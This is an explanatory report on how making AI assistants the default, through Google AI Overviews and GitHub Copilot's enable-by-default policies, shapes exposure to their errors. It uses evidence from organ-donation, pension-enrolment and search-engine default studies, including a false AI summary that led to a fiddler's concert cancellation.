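# How default placement of AI assistants shapes reliance and exposure to errors

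## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be the default?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks when a person writes or speaks to it in ordinary language. In the early days of ChatGPT, people had to seek one out. Software companies have since built assistants into search pages, phones, chat apps, office programs and programming tools, and in many of these the assistant is already on when a person opens them. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), notes that every software update seems to bring new AI features.

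A default is the option a person gets without making a choice. Economists and psychologists have studied defaults for decades, notably in pensions and organ donation, where doing nothing can determine whether a person is enrolled. A default AI assistant is less binding, since people can ignore the answer or button it puts in front of them. But the answer may be wrong, and someone who didn't look for an AI answer may believe it.

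In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, called off a concert that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was arranging there. Its leaders had read online that he had convictions for internet luring and sexual assault, The Globe and Mail reported in *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The false claim came from an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows on some search results pages without the user requesting it. The summary had combined MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same last name. It also said he was on the national sex offender registry, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

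Somebody searched, and Google displayed a summary that the person had not requested. Readers believed it. According to MacIsaac's statement of claim, as National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) relates, the leadership's cancellation of his show followed complaints from community members. He also feared for his safety, and worried that other promoters might have dropped bookings without telling him. The First Nation apologised. MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million, and no court had tested his claims when Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* appeared.

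Being shown an answer, reading it, acting on it and being worse off for it are four separate events, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. In MacIsaac's case, the sequence could have stopped at any point. Google might have shown no summary for that query. After MacIsaac complained publicly, searching for his name alone stopped producing an AI biography, but adding a town connected to the other man still brought up a sexual assault conviction for a time. The searcher might have scrolled past the summary, or opened the underlying articles and noticed that they were about somebody else. The organisers might have phoned MacIsaac before cancelling.

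### The terms

An opt-in feature is off until the person turns it on, and an opt-out feature is on until the person turns it off. An active choice makes the person pick an option, with none preselected. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that hosts software projects, uses the first two in the business plans of its programming assistant, Copilot. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is opt-in for business customers, so it stays off until an administrator turns it on, according to GitHub (2026). Most other new models are opt-out, so they are on until an administrator objects. GitHub is considering making administrators decide explicitly, which would be an active choice.

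AI Overviews don't fit these terms well. They are a default in that they appear without the user choosing them, but users can't switch them off. In the June 2026 version of *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google calls them a core feature of Search that people cannot turn off. Searchers can select the "Web" filter after a search to see only text links. Someone who dislikes the summaries therefore has to apply the filter for every search, after the results page has loaded and may already show a summary.

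During the trial period, people could still join or leave the experiment through Search Labs, Google's testing area. A writer for Android Authority who had switched the summaries off there later found them back, with no way to opt out. Google was revising its Search settings in June 2026, so these details may have changed again. Products that have an assistant on by default can differ a great deal in how hard it is to turn off.

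Placement is where and when an assistant's output appears. For example, Google shows AI Overviews on the results page itself. AI Mode, its conversational search page, replaces the list of results with an AI answer, and a person who starts from an Overview reaches it by expanding the summary and typing a follow-up question. The same false claim could appear in either place, but people are far less likely to see it by accident in AI Mode because getting there takes extra steps.

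Exposure means being shown an assistant's output, whether or not the person reads or believes it. Uptake is the share of people who use an assistant, not just have it. The two are easy to distinguish for a chatbot in its own app, because nobody sees output without typing something. They are harder to distinguish for an AI Overview, because it is unclear whether someone who glanced at a summary on the way to a link has "used" an assistant. A company that counts everyone shown a summary is measuring exposure, even if it calls them users.

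Reliance is acting on an assistant's output instead of one's own judgement or another source. Relying on a correct answer saves time, so reliance is not bad in itself. Overreliance is accepting an output when it is wrong. An experiment that records how often people follow AI advice therefore measures reliance, but it measures overreliance only if it also records how they respond to wrong advice.

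### Four ways to become the default

The simplest way to make an assistant the default is to preinstall it. Microsoft began adding Copilot to Windows 11 through an ordinary update in 2023, and Meta put a button for its assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp's chat screen. The assistant is there by default, but people still have to press the button to use it, so many people can have the assistant while few of them ever see an answer from it.

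An assistant's output can also appear automatically, without the user pressing a button. Google shows an AI Overview when its systems determine that generative AI would be especially helpful for the query, and the searcher doesn't choose whether it appears. AI summaries of notifications and emails appear on phones in the same way. In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries attributed to the BBC a false report that a murder suspect had shot himself. The people who saw it had asked for news alerts, which Apple's AI rewrote automatically. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month.

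Sometimes a person has chosen the assistant but not its settings. GitHub (2026) announced in August 2026 that it was changing the preselected effort level for Copilot's automated code review to "Balanced". The German trade article *Copilot-Umbau* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the previous level was "Lite" and that the change was due from 28 September. The model can also be preselected. *Enterprises can default to auto model selection* (GitHub, 2026) reports that administrators can now start every new conversation on "auto", a setting under which Copilot picks the model, although each user can switch to another for that conversation. Preselecting the model matters for errors because models differ in how often they are wrong.

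The fourth way an assistant becomes the default is through a workplace. If an administrator does nothing, the assistant switches on for everyone in the organisation. Employees then live with a default that someone else left in place, whereas on a phone or a search page the person who leaves the default in place is usually the one who uses it.

### What an administrator's silence means at GitHub

On the Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise plans, administrators set policies on which features, agents and models their company's developers may use. Many of these policies are "unconfigured", meaning that no administrator has made a decision. In November 2025, GitHub fixed a fault so that a policy left unconfigured at the enterprise level would leave the feature disabled in the organisations below it (GitHub, 2025).

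Within a year GitHub reversed this for a large part of the product, beginning with models. Under GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), published on 30 July, administrators had 28 days to set a new global policy before it affected their users. After that, any model that no administrator had explicitly enabled or disabled would follow the global policy, which was set to "enabled" by default. GitHub began enforcing the policy on 26 August, in stages up to 1 September, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026). Models that administrators had explicitly enabled or disabled kept their settings. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, stayed off, as did models that require data retention. All other models continue to follow the global policy, so they change whenever an administrator changes it.

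On 24 September GitHub announced the same treatment for features, effective 22 October. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) lists the options as "Enabled", "Disabled" and "Let organizations decide". The policy covers generally available features, including automated code review and the use of MCP servers, which connect Copilot to tools and data outside the code. Preview features remain opt-in. Choosing "Let organizations decide" does not guarantee that anyone makes a decision. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* warns that any settings an organisation leaves unconfigured also follow the default.

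The features may have switched on later than the announcement suggests. On 25 October, GitHub's policy page listed the model default as active but the feature default as becoming active "soon". Either the rollout was late or the page was out of date.

An unconfigured setting does not reliably show what an organisation wants. One administrator may have studied the new default and been content with it, while another may never have opened the settings page, yet both leave the same record. The second case is inattention, which means failing to consider switching at all, even to an option the person would prefer. GitHub says it is considering an active choice so that every policy would reflect an intentional decision rather than an inferred one.

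Opting out also creates recurring work. GitHub retired three Copilot models on 16 November 2026 and has scheduled seven more for retirement by 18 December. Where the default is on, most replacements appear automatically. Where administrators have turned it off, they have to enable each replacement by hand. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, these organisations are probably the ones that had reviewed their AI tools most carefully. In at least one case, companies that accepted the default also have to act. Claude Fable 5.2, the suggested successor to Claude Fable 5, is off by default, so companies that want it must enable it before 14 December.

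The table compares the main placements and shows what a person or organisation gets by doing nothing. The WhatsApp entry describes the 2025 European launch. The Google and GitHub entries follow the companies' 2026 documentation, including GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*. Information on the separate Copilot app comes from an announcement by GitHub (2026).

| Placement | State without a choice | Way to change it |
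|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Windows 11 | Preinstalled | Uninstall the app |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Button on the chat screen | No setting removes it; the user can ignore it |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Appear on queries that Google's systems select | No standing switch; "Web" filter after each search |
| New Copilot models, business plans | On, with exceptions | Administrator disables the global policy or single models |
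| Unconfigured Copilot features, business plans | On from 22 October 2026, as announced | Administrator selects "Disabled" or rules on each feature |
| Copilot app, business plans | "Enabled everywhere" | Administrator selects "Disabled everywhere" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Copilot, business plans | Off | Administrator turns on its policy |

### From display to harm

The steps in the MacIsaac case can be written as a product:

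harmful errors = occasions × share shown an AI answer × share read × share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted × share that matter

An occasion is a single search, message or task, so ten searches in a day count as ten occasions. "Accepted" means the reader takes the wrong answer as true or acts on it. "Matter" means somebody, not necessarily the reader, ends up worse off. MacIsaac, for example, lost a concert because of the summary, whether or not he had seen it himself.

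The multiplication is exact only if each share is measured among the cases that remain after the previous step. The share wrong must be measured among answers that people read, and the share accepted among wrong answers that people read. A researcher could easily violate this condition by multiplying an error rate from deliberately hard test questions by a reading rate from everyday searches. The result would not describe any real group of searches, because people may read most closely on the questions where the summaries do unusually well or badly.

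The number of harmful errors is a product of several terms, so a decrease in one can offset an increase in another. If a company halves the error rate of its summaries but shows them on twice as many searches, the number of harmful errors stays the same, provided nothing else changes. A more accurate assistant can therefore cause more harm in total if its placement spreads fast enough.

Placement directly affects how often people are shown an assistant's output and how often they read it. Moving a summary from behind a button to the top of a results page means it is shown more often, regardless of users' psychology. People are also more likely to read what is already in front of them than what they have to open. When an administrator's inaction makes a feature available to developers, the effect is less direct, because how often they see its output depends on whether the feature runs automatically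 or waits for them to start it.

The share of answers that are wrong depends mainly on the model and the question. Placement can still affect this share by changing the mix of questions, because automatic summaries also appear for queries that people would never have put to a chatbot.

Placement has its least obvious effect on acceptance. Clifton van der Linden, who studies AI-generated misinformation at McMaster University, told The Globe and Mail that there is evidence that lay users see AI summaries as authoritative. If part of that authority comes from the position at the top of a trusted search page, placement raises the share of wrong answers that people accept. But placement could also lower it, because people who choose to ask an assistant have already decided that its answer is worth having, and may accept it more readily than people who came across the same answer by accident. Google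 tells people to check important information in more than one place, which leaves it to readers to catch the errors.

The product includes every harmful error that a person gets from an AI answer, even errors the person would have made without one. For example, the articles about the other MacIsaac were already online, and a hurried searcher could have confused the two men while scanning a list of links.

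## How much do defaults change in organ donation and pensions, and why?

In organ donation and workplace pensions, researchers can compare a person's recorded status with what happened later. Early studies found that a default could change the recorded status of most people it applied to. Later studies measured the number of donors and the amount saved for retirement, and found much smaller effects.

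### Who counts as an organ donor

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment that asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up (opt-in), another imagined a state where people were donors unless they declined (opt-out), and a third chose with no default. Changing the default status took one mouse click. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 42% chose to donate under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The no-default result suggests that many people in the opt-in group would have agreed to donate if someone had made them decide. However, the experiment measured only hypothetical choices.

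Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. On average, about 15% of people had consented to organ donation in four opt-in countries, compared with 98% in seven opt-out countries (figures summarised in Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*). The rate was 12% in Germany and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria.

Germany's percentage is the share of people who signed up, while Austria's is the share who did not object, including anyone who had never heard of the law. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even famous behavioural scientists have misinterpreted the comparison, for example by describing the percentages as the share of people willing to donate.

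Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of actual deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, using data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion. An increase of 16% would save many lives, but it is far smaller than the sixfold difference in consent.

### Donations after a country switches

Comparing countries can't show how much of even that 16% comes from the default, because opt-out countries may also have better hospitals or more fatal road accidents. Reviews of such comparisons disagree. *Estimated Association Between Organ Availability and Presumed Consent in Solid Organ Transplant* cites one in which opt-out laws went with 20% to 25% more donors. A 2009 review found anything from no significant effect to six more donors per million people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's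 *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?*

Comparing the same country before and after it switched to opt-out removes many of these differences. Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of deceased donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the law's effect. After adjusting for that trend and the pandemic, they found that the switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation. The plausible range ran from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise, which is hard to reconcile with a 20% gain. However, 34 of the 39 opt-out countries they identified had too little data or had presumed consent informally before the law changed, so the result may not hold for countries that switched decades ago.

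*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and a partly different set of countries. It compared the change in donation rates in six countries that switched to opt-out with the change over the same years in 18 that kept opt-in. It also counted living donors, who mostly give a kidney. The table shows its estimates of the yearly effect of switching, in donors per million people. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.05).

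| Country | Year of switch | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

The average gain in deceased donors is about 7%, which could be due to chance but is also consistent with a gain of up to about 18%. Living donors fell by 29%. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that people who believe an opt-out law has solved the shortage feel less need to donate a kidney while alive. In a survey of 435 people, Austrians were less willing than Germans to make a living donation to a friend or a stranger, but just as willing to make one to a close relative.

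The evidence for a fall in living donors is weaker than the average estimate implies. The individual country estimates are statistically significant only for England, the Netherlands and Scotland. All three switched to opt-out during the pandemic, when living transplants dropped sharply in much of Europe. The pandemic also hit the comparison countries, but it may have disrupted their hospitals less.

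### What happens between consent and a transplant

Most of the laws in these studies are "soft": doctors still ask the family, who can refuse. In the UK, only 2.7 million people, or 4% of the population, have opted out, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation there. Yet the share of families who agree to donation fell from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26 (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026). Families refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases that year in which the law presumed consent because the dead person had recorded no decision.

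By contrast, almost 90% of families agreed when they knew that their relative had wanted to donate. Part of that difference must come from who registers, since keen donors probably tend to have relatives who approve. But under an opt-out law, families also can't tell whether a relative who never opted out was content to donate or had never thought about it, much as GitHub can't tell what an administrator wants from an untouched setting. This uncertainty is one of the main concerns of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty*.

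After Wales adopted opt-out organ donation, relatives still thought the decision was theirs, according to *Previous programmes*, a summary by PIRU, a policy research unit that evaluated the law. The Welsh consent rate recovered to 61% in the first 18 months. But *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation* reports that consent also rose, from 58.6% to 63.1%, in the rest of the UK, where the law had not changed. A later study with 33 months of data attributed an increase in consent to the Welsh law, so Wales remains one of the better cases for opt-out.

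A family's agreement does not always lead to a transplant. In *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024) explain that after doctors withdraw treatment, some patients do not die quickly enough for their organs to be usable, and that some patients have no suitable organs. They cite research in which fewer than 20% of eligible donors donated. Few people die in circumstances that allow donation. Between 2014 and 2021, only 6.4% of deaths in English adult critical care led to a donation of organs or tissue.

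Hospitals also need intensive-care beds, surgeons and staff who can approach a grieving family. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* points out that Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England, under a similar legal framework. The default can't explain this difference because both countries have the same one, but nobody has established how much of Spain's lead comes from its hospitals and how much from public attitudes. Even a supporter of opt-out would therefore expect little from the law alone. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review more favourable to presumed consent than Dallacker and colleagues are, also treats it as one factor among many and calls for investment in health care infrastructure.

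### Automatic enrolment in a US pension plan

A 401(k) is a US retirement account that employees pay into from their salary, often with matching contributions from their employer. Employees traditionally had to sign up. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that began enrolling new employees unless they opted out. According to *The Limits of Defaults*, 86% of new employees joined under automatic enrolment, against 50% when they had to sign up.

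In an earlier paper, Choi, Laibson and colleagues report an increase of 48 percentage points among new hires, not 36. The two figures probably differ because of the comparison group. Employees who have to sign up keep joining over time, so the measured increase depends on how long they have had to do so. Across the whole company, including people hired under the old system, participation rose by only 11 points in fifteen months.

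The default also influenced how people saved. The company had to pick a contribution rate and an investment fund for employees who did not choose their own, and a substantial fraction of those who joined under automatic enrolment kept both. Few employees hired before automatic enrolment had picked that combination. Automatic enrolment may therefore have led some people to save who would otherwise have saved nothing, while keeping others from choosing a higher rate or a different fund.

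### How much of the extra saving lasts

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the extra saving remained when employees left their employer. Between 2005 and 2011, nine US firms introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation (a yearly rise in the contribution rate unless the employee opts out) or both. The study compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

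They calculated what each employee's account would hold if it earned a steady 5% a year. Each month the balance changes as follows:

b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(t − 1) + c(t) × (1 + m(t) × v) / 12

Here b is the balance as a fraction of annual salary, c is the employee's contribution rate, m is the employer's matching rate and v is the share of the match that the employee keeps on leaving. After subtracting withdrawals, the researchers calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance. This allowed them to compare someone who left after eight months with someone who stayed for five years.

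The new defaults raised saving by an average of 0.6% of income in the full calculation. That is 77% lower than the 2.6% estimate obtained by looking only at first-year contributions and assuming that 85% of employees would accept auto-escalation. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, auto-escalation added 0.2% where automatic enrolment already existed, and introducing both together added 0.8%.

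Much of the initial gap in participation closes as employees who have to sign up themselves catch up with those enrolled automatically. The National Bureau of Economic Research review *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that, at one company, participation among employees who had to sign up rose from about 25% in their first month to about 80% by their twentieth. For many of them, the default affected when they joined more than whether they did.

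Employees also opt out of later increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% accepted auto-escalation on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. These rates may be unusually low, since about 60% accept in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates instead, the estimated effects rose to 0.9% of income for auto-escalation alone and 1.1% for the two defaults together.

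Job changes account for the rest of the lost savings. At the firms in the study, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years, and many lost part of the employer's match because they hadn't stayed long enough to keep it. Departing employees took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, which are the most likely to be cashed out, partly because employers could close accounts under $1,000 without the owner's consent.

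Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. But several of the losses also appear in much larger datasets. In one dataset of more than two million plan participants, 40% of departing workers cashed out their entire account.

### How large default effects are on average

Organ donation and pensions may be unusual cases, since researchers tend to repeat the most striking examples. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out default increased choice of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when people chose yes or no.

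Results varied widely around that average, so a new default may not have a 27-point effect. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 comparisons, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two, where preselecting an option made people less likely to take it. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults worked better in decisions about buying goods or services than elsewhere, and may have worked less well in environmental decisions.

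The average could also be too high if studies that found no effect went unpublished. Researchers have good reason to suspect this in work on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), whose findings Choi and colleagues summarise, compared published academic studies with trials by government "nudge units". The government trials found smaller effects, and publication bias explained 60% to 70% of the difference. But they left out nudges that change the default.

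Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average default effect. One statistical method estimated that eight studies were missing and that including them would have raised the average to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that researchers may not bother to publish yet another large default effect. A second test found no significant imbalance. They advise caution because such tests can mislead when results vary this much. Johnson, who ran the organ donation experiment, co-wrote the paper. *The Limits of Defaults* is more critical of the field and describes recent default effects as smaller and less consistent than the early ones.

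The dispute over publication bias concerns how much defaults change what people choose. Even if the 27-point estimate is exactly right for choices, it is a poor guide to the effect on donations or savings, because in those cases the effect shrank mostly after people had chosen.

### Why people stay with a default

The simplest explanation is effort. Opting out can require a form, a phone call or an evening of reading. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began to require a notarised statement, which presumably kept some objectors on the register. Effort can't fully explain the effect of defaults, because a 40-point gap remained in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment when switching took one click. In pensions, though, a modest amount of effort may be enough to explain it. Choukhmane (2024), as Choi and colleagues describe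 the work, can reproduce employees' behaviour with a model in which switching feels as bad as losing $250. New hires who may leave before they can keep their employer's matching contributions have little to gain from signing up quickly, so even a little effort can delay them.

People may keep a default because they never think about it or because switching takes effort, and records don't distinguish the two because the person does nothing in either case. A reminder can help separate them, since someone who has already decided that switching isn't worth the trouble will probably ignore it, while someone who never considered switching may do so. Choi and colleagues suspect that their employees opted out of auto-escalation more often than Vanguard's because they were more aware of the dates, which would point to inattention at Vanguard. That explanation is a guess, but economists have measured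 inattention more directly among people who use search engines. Inattention can't explain much of the organ donation experiment, because the researchers put the question to everyone.

People may also take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea thought employees kept the default fund partly because they saw it as a recommendation from the company. If so, the effect should depend on who chose the default, which wouldn't matter if people kept defaults only to save effort. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, found that defaults have less effect when people distrust whoever set them.

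Finally, a default can become the reference point people use to judge the alternatives. Losses tend to feel larger than equal gains, so a person who already counts as a donor may focus on what they would lose by leaving the register. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010), another study that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, found that a policy became more attractive when researchers arbitrarily labelled it the status quo. Effort can't explain this result, because a label doesn't make switching any harder.

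Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare three of these explanations across all 58 results. Two trained raters scored each study on how far its design implied a recommendation, made the default easier than switching, and presented the default as the status quo. They did not score inattention. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher for recommendation or status quo, although the status quo result weakened under a stricter analysis. Ease scores had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, and the raters had to infer what participants were thinking from a description of the design.

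### What carries over to AI assistants

An employee can join a pension by doing nothing once and stay in it for years, whereas someone who searches the web every day keeps seeing AI Overviews and can scroll past each one. The default determines what appears on the page, but the person decides each time whether to read it and whether to believe it. Auto-escalation is the nearest pension equivalent because the default applies again every year, and in the 21 plans acceptance fell with each date. People may likewise learn to skip an assistant they don't want, or they may equally grow used to it, since reading a summary takes little effort while a higher pension contribution cuts take-home pay.

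The idea that people treat a default as advice probably carries over best to AI assistants. An employee may see a preselected fund as the company's recommendation, much as a searcher may see the summary at the top of the page as Google's best answer. In both cases, trust in the company should matter. Users can't switch AI Overviews off permanently, but they can ignore them with almost no effort. Effort therefore helps explain why the summaries are still there, but not why people would believe them. People could also use the first answer they read as a reference point for whatever they read next, but the donation and pension studies didn't test anything like that.

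In both organ donation and pensions, the default changed people's recorded status far more than it changed the final outcome. Counts of people who have an AI assistant have the same limitation. The number of developers who have access to Copilot because no administrator objected doesn't measure how much they use it, just as the 96% of the UK population who haven't opted out of organ donation doesn't measure how many organs are donated.

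Default AI answers may still have large effects in the end. A donation requires a death in the right circumstances, a family's agreement and a surgical team, and a pension takes decades to build up, so the default's effect can fade along the way. A wrong AI answer can do harm within minutes if one reader believes it, and often nobody else can stop it.

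## Why do most people keep the search engine they were given?

Pension records don't show whether people keep a default out of inattention or to avoid effort. Search engines offer a better test, because changing the default takes a few clicks and researchers can track which engine a person uses each day. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on why Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Google may be better than its rivals, but people may also underrate the rivals, find switching a nuisance, or never consider switching.

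Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, and it would have little reason to do so if defaults had no effect. Yet the company has argued that competition is "only a click away". In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search.

### Four groups of Google users

In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a company that pays people to take surveys. Of these, 2,354 desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used from two weeks before the first survey to two months after it. The results come from the 1,461 who searched regularly, consistently used one search engine and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them used Google and the rest used Bing.

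The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. The Active Choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and the survey then showed them how to set it. People in the Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default and using it for at least 90% of their searches over two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back. The Switch Bonus group received a similar offer for two weeks, at $1, $10 or $25, but at the end they had to choose between the two engines. A small control group learned how to change their bookmarks.

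| Group of Google users | People | Bing's share of their searches, weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | 385 | 22% |
| Default Change | 136 | 40% |

The shares include people who turned down the money. The Switch Bonus row leaves out participants for whom the extension also changed Bing's results pages.

Making people choose a search engine changed almost nothing, as only 1.2% of the Google users in the Active Choice group, or about two people, picked Bing. The group was so small that the true rate could be a few points higher, but it is clearly low. Yet 56% of Google users had named the browser's default as a reason for using Google. Both findings can be true because a default can decide which engine people start with even if they would have picked the same one themselves.

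Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect. When offered $10, 58% of Google users switched, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. People who accept such an offer may already have been unusually open to Bing, so comparing whole groups is more reliable. By the last week, Bing had 22% of searches in the Switch Bonus group and 2.5% in the Active Choice group.

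A $1 payment gave Bing 31% of searches during the two weeks, while a $25 payment raised its share to only 74%. Many people evidently didn't mind much which engine they used, although 61% of Google users had rated Google "a lot better" than Bing. Others wouldn't leave Google even for $25.

### One hundred people moved to Bing

In the Default Change group, 81% accepted the $10. Among those who switched, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

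Suppose that 100 people accept Bing as their new default. Two months later, 46 still use Bing and 54 have gone back to Google. Allcott and colleagues asked some of the people who stayed why. Of those surveyed, 38% said they preferred Bing, equivalent to about 17 of the 46, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, equivalent to about 19. These counts are approximate because only a random subset received the survey and people could give more than one reason.

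People may not describe their own motives accurately, but the table lets us check their answers against their behavior. The Switch Bonus group had two weeks to get to know Bing and the Default Change group was paid for only two days, yet Bing ended up with almost twice the share in the Default Change group. The main difference is that nobody made that group choose again. Part of the gap may also exist because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, so more of them tried Bing at all.

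### When a person switches

The researchers turned this reasoning into a model. In each two-week period, a person either pays attention to the choice of search engine or doesn't. Someone who isn't paying attention keeps the engine they already have. Someone who is paying attention switches if

q + x − c > 0

Here q is how much better the person believes the other engine to be, x is their personal taste for it, and c is the cost of switching, spread over the time they expect to use the new engine. The model assumes that people judge their default engine correctly but may be wrong about one they have never used. If a fraction f of people never pay attention, the share who end up with the engine that isn't their default is

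share = (1 − f) × (proportion of people for whom q + x − c > 0)

Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of people are persistently inattentive to their choice of search engine, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. The others have an 82% chance of considering the choice in any two weeks. Switching costs were negligible, at less than half a cent per two weeks. The median user of Chrome, Google's browser, would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying Bing. The 21-cent drop is small, but so many people are close to indifferent that it is enough to change the choice many of them make.

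Few people in the Active Choice group switched, even though an estimated third of people are inattentive, because inattention only affects people who would switch if they thought about it. Its effect is therefore larger when the default suits fewer people. Of 100 Chrome users, about three would pick Bing if asked, so inattention keeps roughly one of them on Google. If Bing were the default and preferences stayed the same, 97 would want to leave, and inattention would keep about 33 of them on Bing.

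"Inattention" may be too narrow a name for what the researchers measured. Some of the people who stayed with Bing said that changing back was too much effort, which sounds like a switching cost. But the estimated switching cost is near zero because removing it made so little difference in the Active Choice group. Someone who intends to switch but keeps putting it off will therefore look inattentive in the model, so the 34% probably includes some procrastination.

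However, Google is popular mainly because people prefer it, not because they are inattentive. When the researchers removed inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs from the model all at once, Bing's share of the US desktop market rose from 11% to 24%, and Google kept the other three quarters.

In theory, even a tiny switching cost could matter if search engines improve as more people use them. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models a default that makes a few people stay, which gives the default engine more data and its rival less, which in turn persuades more people to stay. The default shifts the market by

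c / (2 × (t − n))

where c is again the switching cost, t measures how strongly tastes differ between people, and n measures how much an engine improves with use. With t = 1, raising n from 0 to 0.9 makes the effect of the same switching cost ten times as large.

Bing's search records suggest that this effect is weak. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than their experimental results, partly because they had to extrapolate from new and fairly rare searches.

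### A default decides what people learn about

Google users who tried Bing for two weeks rated it more highly afterward. Before the trial, they rated Bing's overall quality relative to Google's at −1.43 on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better). After the trial, the gap was about a third smaller. Of those who then chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

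Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default position works mainly by keeping people from trying Bing. People who never try Bing don't find out that they have underrated it, so they pick Google even when they have to choose. Requiring a choice can correct for inattention, but it doesn't give people experience with Bing.

Most Bing users presumably knew Google already, which makes them a useful comparison. When the survey made them choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google. Paying Bing users to use Google for two weeks made no detectable difference. Google's share afterwards was 16%, compared with 18% among Bing users who had only made an active choice. However, the analysis included only 65 Bing users, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

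The researchers also tested what happens when a search engine gets worse. For half of the $10 Switch Bonus group, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary links on each Bing results page. People apparently noticed that the results were worse, since they clicked the top link much less often and gave Bing lower ratings. Google users' ratings suggest that they had expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as the reversed ones. But Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

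Participants who accepted the $10 also rated Google's AI chat slightly better than Bing's before the trial (−0.34) and slightly worse afterwards (about +0.30). The researchers didn't record how much people used the chat feature or whether its answers were right. Still, changing the search default was enough to change people's opinion of an AI product that came with it.

This matters for AI assistants because a company that already has a popular search page, phone or office program can get hundreds of millions of people to try its assistant. A rival without such a product has to persuade people to seek out its assistant. If people also underrate assistants they haven't tried, many will stay with the first one they use, even if switching is easy and they sometimes consider it.

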